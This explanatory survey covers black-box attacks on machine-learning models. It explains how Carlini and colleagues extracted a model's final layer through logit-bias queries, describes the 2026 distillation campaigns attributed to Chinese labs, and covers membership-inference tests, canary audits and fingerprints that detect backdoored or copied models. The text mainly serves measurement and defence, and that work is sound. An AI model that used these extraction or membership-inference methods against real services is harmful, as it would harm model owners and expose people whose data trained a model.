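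Carlini and colleagues knew of no service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A large enough bias brings any token into the top five. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each logit, and subtracting the log-probability of a fixed reference token from the others cancels that number. Because the reference token takes one of the five places, each query revealed four logits. For a hidden size of 2,048, a copier needs slightly more than 2,048 logits for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. That is about 4.2 million logits, or roughly a million queries.

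With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size found | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for the two oldest models and deleted the data afterwards.

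Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack. As long as users can add a bias, they can adjust it until the model outputs a different token, which is again bisection on labels. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities, and was slightly less precise. This label-only attack still depends on the bias setting and recovers only the last layer.

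After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defenses include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has $4{,}096\times32{,}000$ weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. They did not settle whether attacks like theirs add to the threat from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the target's answers.

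### Choosing the queries for a trained copy

Training a copy works for a model of any size, but the copy rarely matches its target exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites an experiment in which the copier had all the target's training data and settings and still reached at most 93.4% fidelity. One reason is randomness. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, even small variations in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic stop two training runs from producing identical networks. A provider who measures 93% fidelity therefore can't assume that the missing 7% is due to protection against copying. She can train her own model twice and measure how often the two versions agree, which gives a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

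Below that ceiling, the copy's quality depends on which inputs the copier sends. Inputs like those of real users are the natural choice, because the copier usually wants the copy to match the model on real use, but she may not have any. Unrelated public data is easy to get and can still be useful. A bird classifier that receives photographs of furniture returns a probability for every species, and those probabilities contain some information about how it weighs shapes and colours. If the classifier returns only labels, the copier learns much less from the same photographs, and some species may hardly ever be returned.

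The copier makes better use of either pool with active selection, which means querying the inputs on which her early copies are uncertain or disagree. If she has no data, she can train a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the target give different answers. Training it requires knowing how the target's output responds to small changes in the input. With black-box access, she has to estimate this from extra queries, so a generator usually needs the most queries of any source.

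Boundary samples can be a poor use of queries, even in one dimension, although the boundary determines every label. Suppose a classifier outputs yes above 0.3 and in a narrow band from 0.10 to 0.14. The copier has 100 label queries and gives every untested input the label of its nearest tested neighbour.

| Use of 100 queries | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| All spent bisecting between 0 and 1 | 96.0% |
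| All random | About 98.5% |
| 70 random, then 30 bisecting the gaps they reveal | About 99.8% |

Bisection locates the switch at 0.3 within ten queries, and the other 90 only add decimal places. None of its queries land near the band, which covers 4% of the inputs. Random queries nearly always hit the band but locate its edges only roughly. Boundary samples are useful once broader sampling has found where the boundaries are.

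The number of queries needed for each boundary sample matters more with images. HopSkipJump needed thousands of queries to find one point on the boundary close to a given photograph, enough to label thousands of ordinary photographs. Bisecting between two photographs of different classes takes only about ten queries, but it ends at a blend of the two that no user would send.

A language model answers in whole texts, so the copier can also choose what kind of text to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, lists several uses of a teacher, the model that supplies the training data, in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The copier can collect the teacher's worked solutions, have it correct the reasoning of the copier's own model (the student), or have it grade the student's answers. The Forum acknowledges that customers make all of these requests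 for legitimate reasons.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation is also a standard way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

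| Company | Exchanges | What the queries targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic made the attribution itself and says it relied on IP addresses, request details, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It matched details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with that company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

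These are plausible grounds, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. It also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much anyone copied. Some of the accounts belonged to resellers who mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and nobody has published a measurement of how much better any of the three companies' models became.

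In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied this and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence.

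Anthropic made larger claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 23 million exchanges from May to July to Moonshot, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. It also accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, which would not appear as queries from SenseTime. Anthropic named seven China-based labs and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, according to a news report on the site of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

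Anthropic alleges that in ten days Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, through 5,380 accounts, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If this is true, Moonshot had an unusual source of samples, because its inputs came directly from real use and it did not need to invent or select them. Each account would have averaged only about six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might send.

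NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

OpenAI described a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, within a wider cluster of over 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign. Tom's Hardware reported that the attempts were "not necessarily successful",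 and OpenAI gave no success rate.

### What reasoning traces add to a student

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Developers usually show users only a summary of it. Like a gradient or a counterfactual, the full trace is an explanation that may be more useful than the answer for copying the model, because it includes the intermediate steps.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment to measure how much more a student model learns when it also sees its teacher's exact reasoning traces. All the students started from the same pretrained model. One kind trained on what users normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other kind also trained on the exact reasoning traces. The tasks involved harmless programming and defensive cybersecurity work, and OpenAI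 wanted to know how much general skill at cyberattacks the students would pick up from them.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a student learns to imitate the teacher's text, students trained on exact traces usually did better than those trained on summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training by reinforcement learning, the students trained on exact traces led only at the highest amount of compute tested, and those trained on summaries led with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only the lead at higher amounts of compute, which makes the advantage sound more general than it was.

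OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results give this some support, particularly against a copier who can let the student think for a long time. Both groups had the summaries, so the study measured only what the traces added and doesn't show that summaries are safe to release. A copier can also train another model to write out plausible full reasoning from an answer and its summary, then train the student on that reasoning.

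### How a provider can measure its own exposure

A provider can measure how much of its model can be copied before a rival tries to copy it. It trains a student model on a fixed number of its own model's answers, tests the student on new questions, and repeats this with more answers to plot the student's capability against the number of answers used. Training on any model's answers may improve a student, so the provider also needs a control group of students trained on a freely available model's answers to the same prompts.

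| Answers used | Student of the provider's model | Student of the free model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 43% | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 55% | 49% | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 66% | 53% | 13 points |

With 100,000 answers, the student gains 26 points and closes 65% of the gap to the provider's model. The free model could have supplied 13 of those points, so the provider's own answers account for the other 13. If the test has 500 questions, the difference between two students has a standard error of up to about 3 points, and results will also vary between training runs. The 1-point difference at the smallest budget is therefore too small to show a real difference by itself.

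The budget on the horizontal axis should be the total number of answers a copier could collect across all her accounts. Even with a limit of 100 answers per account, 24,000 accounts would yield 2.4 million. The campaigns in Anthropic's February post ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, so a curve that stops at 10,000 answers would cover none of them.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities also depend on how much compute is available to train it, so the provider should repeat the test with stronger students and more training. In OpenAI's result, the better kind of training data changed with the amount of compute students could use to answer, which suggests varying that amount too. The tests should cover dangerous skills that none of the training prompts mention, because a student may acquire them from ordinary coding work.

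The student model used in the test also has to learn as efficiently as a determined copier's student would. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a contest between a teacher that must keep its answers useful and a student that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. A student that weights every answer equally may learn less from the same budget, so a provider that tests only with such a student could underestimate how much of its model can be copied, just as testing a classifier only with a weak attack can overstate its robustness.

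## Measuring what queries reveal about the training data

Queries can reveal which records a model learned from, as well as how it behaves. Membership inference means judging from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. People can also use membership inference to check whether a company removed their data from a model. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. Stronger attacks try to recover part or all of a training record.

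### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training records. For a classifier, the loss on a record is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so training raises $p$ on the training records. Only part of this improvement carries over to new records.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compared how models perform on training images and new ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their standard models labelled 99.9% of the training images and 93.6% of the new ones correctly, but the average loss was 71 times higher on new images (0.2272, against 0.0032 on training images). Those losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct label of about 99.7% on training images and 80% on new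 ones.

The simplest membership test classifies a record as training data if its loss is below a cut-off. It works badly because a model gives many easy records a low loss whether or not it trained on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested it on images, half of which were in the training data. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were in the training data, and among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record was not in the training data, but a low loss is weak evidence that it was.

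### Comparing the answer with reference models

To interpret the loss on a record, the tester needs to know what the loss would have been with and without that record in the training data. She can estimate this by training reference models, also called shadow models, which are stand-ins whose training data she knows. Shokri and colleagues introduced them in 2017 and used their outputs to train another network to recognise training records in general. Carlini and colleagues instead use them to estimate the expected loss for each record separately.

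The tester gathers data similar to the target's and trains many reference models on random halves of it, so each record is in about half of the training sets. She notes the probability $p$ that each model gives the record's correct label and converts it to log-odds, $\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the log-odds roughly follow a normal distribution. She fits one normal distribution to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. Finally, she queries the target and calculates the likelihood ratio

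$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

In this example, the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on each of two records, so $\phi$ is 3.89 for both. All the standard deviations are 1.

| Record | Mean log-odds when trained with it | Mean log-odds when trained without it | Likelihood ratio |
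|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4.0 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Easy | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.96 |

The target model is 65 times as likely to give this answer if it trained on the unusual record as if it didn't. The same answer for the easy record isn't evidence either way, because any model would have given it.

The test needs few queries but requires training many reference models. With 256 reference models and a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, Carlini and colleagues found 5.6% of the members in CIFAR-10 using one query per image. Adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted versions raised it to 8.4%. Using 162 versions did not raise it further. They also tried a form of the test that needs less computation. It uses only reference models trained without the record and checks whether the target model is unusually confident compared with them. The tester can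 train these models before knowing which records to test. This version found 7.1% of the members.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership test. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first meaningfully violates anyone's privacy.

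The share of flags that are right also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If that share is $\pi$, the test's precision is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test flags, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Here is what happens with 100,000 candidates and a true-positive rate of 5%:

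| Candidates who are members | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 50 | 1 | 98% |

Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. In the third row, two out of three records that the same test flags are non-members. The likelihood ratio must also be combined with the share of candidates that are members. If that share is 1%, the odds that the unusual record is a member start at 1 to 99, and a ratio of 65 raises them to 65 to 99, or about a 40% chance.

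Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. On CIFAR-10, this separates attacks that look similar by accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced set | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

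Other measures remain common. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) attacked models that detect security flaws in code. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and the true-positive rate, above 0.95 on balanced data. If precision and the true-positive rate were both 95%, the false-positive rate would be 5%. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, if 1% of candidates were members, only 16% of the candidates flagged as members would be members.

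The tester also has to set her threshold without knowing which records are members. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the reference models alone, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On their standard CIFAR-10 models, precision (the share of flagged records that were members) averaged 95% when 1% of candidates were members. On models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033% and precision fell to 67%. With the threshold set on the target itself to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test found 10.3% of members in the standard models and 2.7% in those with stronger measures. Starting from a model pre-trained on other images reduced this share to 0.5% and made the classifier more accurate.

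The flagged records also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure 12 times, changing only the random choices in training. The test flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Rankings were steadier, with any two runs sharing an average of 330 of their top 500 images. A single run is therefore more useful for finding the most exposed region of the data than for proving that a particular record leaks.

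### Choosing which records to query

Some records are far more exposed than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images to a training set of 50,000 and, for each image, compared the losses of models trained with it and models trained without it. The two distributions mostly overlapped for ordinary images, were further apart for images from another collection, and were furthest apart for images with randomly chosen labels. A model can learn to recognize a cat from thousands of other pictures, but it is unlikely to label a particular cat a truck unless it trained on that picture with that label.

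A tester with a small query budget can use these differences, provided she can find the exposed records before she queries the target. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, do this by giving each candidate $z$ the score

$$r(z)=\mu_{\text{out}}(z)-\mu_{\text{in}}(z).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is the average loss of reference models trained without the record, and $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is the average for those trained with it. If the averages are 2.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.4 and the record is worth querying. If they are 0.11 and 0.10, the score is 0.01 and querying the target will give almost no information about membership. A high score means that a test could probably determine whether the record is a member, not that it is one. The tester queries the target with the highest-scoring records and applies any existing membership test to the answers.

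Zhao and colleagues tried this on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them members, with 128 pairs of reference models. The table shows how many images they had to test with the likelihood ratio to find a given number of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Members to find | Random order | Ranked order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,612 | 1,030 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 20,976 | 2,140 | 90% |
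| 2,000 | 41,798 | 5,296 | 87% |

The savings were 80% to 84% on a second image collection and 61% to 65% on a third, where members were easier to find even in random order. The lowest-ranked fifth of the CIFAR-10 images was hardly worth querying, because the test did little better than guessing there. Its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, was 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

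A real tester shouldn't expect the same savings, because Zhao and colleagues used the membership labels to select equal numbers of high-ranking members and non-members, then chose the threshold that worked best on each selection. Of the 1,030 images in the first row, 515 were non-members, so wrongly flagging even one would have put the false-positive rate above 0.1%. Flagging none of the 515 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and choosing the threshold afterwards weakens the evidence further. They tested only image classifiers, so the method may not work on text. The reference models also require a lot of compute, although a single pair ranked images nearly as well as 128 pairs did, with an AUC of 0.961 versus 0.976 on the top fifth of images.

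Results on selected records overstate the average exposure, but the average can hide records that are much more exposed. On a model trained to reduce overfitting, Zhao and colleagues found an AUC of 0.582 for all 50,000 candidates and 0.808 for the 5,000 ranked highest. An auditor should report both figures, because the average understates the risk to the people in those 5,000 records.

Removing the exposed records from the training data may not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a new model on half of the 30,000 lowest-ranked images and used the other half as non-members. The AUC was 0.596, compared with 0.768 when they did the same with 30,000 random images. That is a large improvement, but the test could still tell some members from non-members, even though these images had been among the least exposed. *Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier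 work in which removing the most vulnerable records made others vulnerable.

### Making a more informative query

The tester can send an altered version of the record instead of the record itself. Wen and colleagues slightly change an image's pixels so that reference models trained on the original become more confident in its label and reference models trained without it become less confident. They then send the altered image to the target model. This resembles DeepXplore's search for inputs on which models disagree, but here the models differ in whether they trained on the record.

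A query can easily end up working only on the reference models. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, enough for the search to find a query that perfectly separates 64 reference models but reveals nothing about the target. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting how much the search could change the image and by using only a few randomly chosen reference models at each step.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, ten optimised queries per image found 22.0% of members, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary likelihood ratio test. Random noise of the same size gave no improvement. When all the reference models were trained without the image, optimised queries raised the share from 9.9% to 12.6%. These gains are useful, but the optimisation takes much more computation than mirroring or shifting an image. Wen and colleagues also expect it to be harder for text and tables, which can't be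 changed by tiny amounts.

### When the test detects a date instead of membership

A membership test needs non-members that resemble the members in every other way. With CIFAR-10, researchers get them by splitting the data at random before training. They can't do this with a language model that someone else has already trained, so many studies used text from before the model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members.

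The members and non-members then differ in more than whether they were in the training data. If the cut-off was the end of 2023, a rule that labels every article with no mention of 2024 or later as a member could score well without querying the model. Differences in style cause the same problem, such as when the members are encyclopedia entries and the non-members are blog posts. A tester can check for such differences by training a simple classifier on the texts alone. If the classifier can tell the groups apart without the model's answers, a high score on the membership test isn't good evidence of leakage.

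*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies using a cut-off date had claimed AUCs of about 0.8. In controlled comparisons, including those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the attacks often did barely better than guessing. The poor results might mean that language models leak little about membership, or that the attacks were too weak, since nearly all of them avoided the computation needed to train reference models.

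Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew the training sets at random from a fixed collection of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Each target model went through its training data once, as is common for large models. With 128 reference models, the likelihood ratio test had an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699 across target sizes, with no steady trend as size increased.

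The strong test did find leakage, so the near-random results were partly due to weak attacks. But it still scored well below 0.8, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences between the texts. The models and attacks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much. Repetition made membership easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters twice on half of its data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

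These results don't show that large commercial models are safe. The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, and AUC can be low even when a few records are very exposed, as with the image classifier. The results do give good reason to doubt claims that a particular text was in a commercial model's training data when the only evidence is the model's confidence. People outside the company probably couldn't train 128 comparable models to check.

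### Planting records to measure leakage

An auditor who works with the developer can avoid the problem of mismatched groups by planting artificial records, known as canaries, in the training data. (Wen and colleagues use "canary" differently, for their optimised queries.) She tosses a coin to decide whether to include each canary, so the planted and withheld canaries don't differ systematically in date or style. After training, she tests all of them, guesses which were included, and checks her guesses against the coin tosses. Carlini and colleagues note that changing the training process takes extra work upfront, which helps explain why auditors more often run an ordinary membership test.

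The result can give a lower bound on leakage in terms of differential privacy. Training has $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. An auditor who starts with even odds that a canary was planted then can't reach odds above $e^\varepsilon$ to 1, whatever test she uses. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, she can expect to be right about at most $e/(1+e)$, or about 73%, of the canaries she flags.

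Suppose she makes 2,000 canaries, decides in advance to flag the 300 with the highest scores, and finds that 290 of those were planted. The odds are 290 to 10, so her estimate is $\varepsilon\ge\ln 29\approx3.4$. To allow for luck, she uses the 95% lower confidence limit for her accuracy, which is about 94.4% instead of 96.7%, and gets

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{0.944}{0.056}\approx 2.8.$$

If the developer promised an $\varepsilon$ of 1, either the proof or the code is almost certainly wrong. Many real guarantees also allow a small probability of exceeding the limit, which lowers the bound slightly. The number of flags limits how large a bound she can show. Even if all 300 were right, the bound would be only about 4.6.

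The bound is one-sided, so failing to detect the canaries doesn't prove that the model leaks little. Her test may be weak, or the canaries may be too easy to predict from the rest of the data. Following the example of Carlini and colleagues' mislabelled images, she could use canaries that the model can't learn from the rest of the data, such as random strings for a language model. These canaries measure leakage in something close to the worst case. To measure leakage of ordinary customer emails, she also needs canaries that look like them.

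Hayes and colleagues found that texts a language model saw late in training tended to be more exposed, and that length also affected exposure. An auditor who plants every canary near the start of training could therefore miss leakage from later records. She can scatter the canaries at random through the training data and match their lengths to the records that concern her.

Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect, but the result then shows less about the privacy of a single record. With four copies of each canary, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record allows odds of up to $e^{4\varepsilon}$, so a measured exponent of 2.8 shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.7. Repeated canaries are still useful if real records also appear several times, as a widely copied web page might.

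Detecting a canary is also different from getting the model to write it out. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and whether they could extract it. An auditor worried that a model will repeat private text therefore has to test for that separately, for example by giving the model the start of each canary and checking whether it writes the rest.

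## Samples that identify a model or show that it has changed

Someone who pays for a model usually can't see which one answers. A cloud company might compress a customer's classifier to save money, an intruder might plant a backdoor in it, or a reseller might answer with a cheaper language model than the one it advertises. A developer may also worry that a rival's product is a copy of its own model. A model fingerprint is a set of inputs whose answers identify a model or show that someone has altered it. It can help in all these cases, but the choice of inputs depends on the purpose. A tester who wants to detect tampering looks for a fragile fingerprint, whose answers change if anyone alters the weights, while one who wants to recognise a copy looks for a robust fingerprint, whose answers stay the same after fine-tuning but differ on independently trained models.

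### Inputs that react to small changes

In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how a customer could make a fragile fingerprint before uploading a model. If someone changes the weights $W$ by a small amount $\Delta w$, the output $f(W,x)$ changes by roughly the gradient $\partial f/\partial W$ times $\Delta w$. The customer can't predict $\Delta w$, so she looks for an input where the gradient is large:

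$$v=\arg\max_x\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_F^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert x-v_0\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

The norm adds up the squared sensitivity of every output to every weight. If a model computes $wx$, raising $w$ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 at $x=1$ and by 0.1 at $x=10$, so the output is more sensitive to $w$ at $x=10$. The search starts from an ordinary image $v_0$ and stays close to it, which makes the sample hard for the cloud company to spot. The customer needs the weights to make the samples but can use them with only black-box access.

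A single sample can miss changes to a model, because if a neuron outputs zero on that sample, small changes to the weights connected to the neuron don't affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 samples and picked a few greedily, each time taking the one that activated the most neurons that the samples already picked had not. Neuron coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a test set will find, but it has a clearer justification for detecting changes to a model's weights.

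They tried this on image classifiers, using only the top label. The table gives the share of trials in which the tester missed the tampering because no label changed.

| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning towards any wrong answer | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning towards one wrong answer | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
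| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

For the first kind of poisoning, the tester would have needed 125 ordinary images to reduce the miss rate to 0.1%, compared with two sensitive samples. The figures for compression are less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 18 as the number of samples needed for that rate. He and colleagues maximised the gradient only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

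*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that directly targets changes in the label. It looks for points where several decision boundaries meet, by choosing a set $S$ of classes and altering an image to maximise $-\sum_{i\in S}y_i\log y_i$, where $y_i$ is the probability of class $i$. This pushes the classes in $S$ towards a tie. If $K$ classes tie exactly and tampering shifts their scores slightly at random, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the label changes with probability $1-1/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

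More classes did help, even though real samples only come close to a tie and real tampering isn't random. Against a subtle attack on a classifier of small photographs, the detection rate with one sample rose from 35.7% with two classes to 65.2% with ten. With five samples and enough classes, Bai and colleagues detected all six kinds of tampering every time. They ran 1,000 tests for each kind, but on only ten tampered models, so the perfect score is less conclusive than it sounds. Their proof that more classes help adds little. It assumes that tampering changes each probability by zero on average, so their measure of sensitivity depends only on the original model's output and would be the same if nobody had tampered with the model.

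### How many samples to send

If a change flips each sample's label independently with probability $p$, then $n$ samples detect it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.3$, ten samples detect it 97% of the time. But flips are often correlated, because samples may lie near the same part of the decision boundary or depend on the same neurons. In each row below, a sample flips 30% of the time on average.

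| How the flips occur | Detected with 10 samples | Detected with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| Half of all changes flip 60% of samples, and the others flip none | 50% | 50% |
| All samples flip together or not at all | 30% | 30% |

In the last two rows, adding samples of the same kind doesn't help, because the tester needs samples that each miss different things. Selecting samples by neurons, as He and colleagues did, seems to have achieved this. One sample missed 48.93% of compressed models, so two independent samples should have missed about 24%, but the chosen pairs missed only 15.56%.

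Another way to detect a change is to place two samples on opposite sides of a model's decision boundary, so that one of them changes label whichever way the boundary moves. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested such pairs on models fine-tuned with tiny learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At a rate of one billionth, the pairs detected the change 78% of the time on small photographs, while ordinary test images never changed label.

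A sample this sensitive might also produce a false alarm when the service switches to a new graphics card. Computers round the result of each calculation, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so an untouched model can produce slightly different scores on different hardware. When the top two scores are nearly tied, that difference can be enough to change the label. He and colleagues claim a guaranteed false-positive rate of zero, but the guarantee assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. A tester can guard against these false alarms by running the samples on the original model with every type of hardware and numerical precision the service might use, and discarding those whose labels vary, though she will lose some of her most sensitive samples.

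### Recognising a copy

Someone who copies a model will probably alter it, so a robust fingerprint can't require every answer to match. *Copy, Right?*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes IPGuard, which tests a suspect model on points near the decision boundary of the owner's model. If the two models give the same label on most of these points, IPGuard classifies the suspect as a copy. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) attributes a related method to Lukas. This method searches for adversarial examples that fool the owner's model and copies of it but not independent models. The owner has to train copies and independent models to find these examples.

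Chen, Wang and colleagues' own tool, DeepJudge, combines several measurements. For a black-box test, it makes a set $T$ of adversarial examples against the owner's model $f$ and compares that model's accuracy on them with the accuracy of the suspect $\hat f$:

$$\mathrm{RobD}=\left|\mathrm{Acc}(\hat f,T)-\mathrm{Acc}(f,T)\right|.$$

The examples fool $f$ by design. A suspect that shares its boundary should make many of the same mistakes, which gives a small distance, while an independent model should get most of them right. The other black-box measure compares the two models' output probabilities. With white-box access, DeepJudge also compares the outputs of neurons and layers. These are the black-box results on CIFAR-10:

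| Suspect | Accuracy distance (RobD) | Output distance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 0.237 | 0.197 |
| Copy, 60% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.318 | 0.233 |
| Independent model, same training data | 0.920 | 0.603 |
| Independent model, other half of the data | 0.926 | 0.615 |
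| Threshold for calling it a copy | 0.816 | 0.537 |

The gap is wide, but the study provides less evidence about false accusations, the error that matters most. DeepJudge sets its threshold by calculating a 99% lower confidence bound on the distances of independent models and multiplying it by 0.9. For the accuracy distance, the bound is 0.907, barely below the average of 0.923, so it describes the average independent model, and many individual ones would fall below it. Most of the protection against false accusations comes from the factor of 0.9, which the researchers chose by hand. They tested 24 independent models and accused none, which is compatible with a false-accusation rate of up to about 12%, and they had used the same models to help set the threshold.

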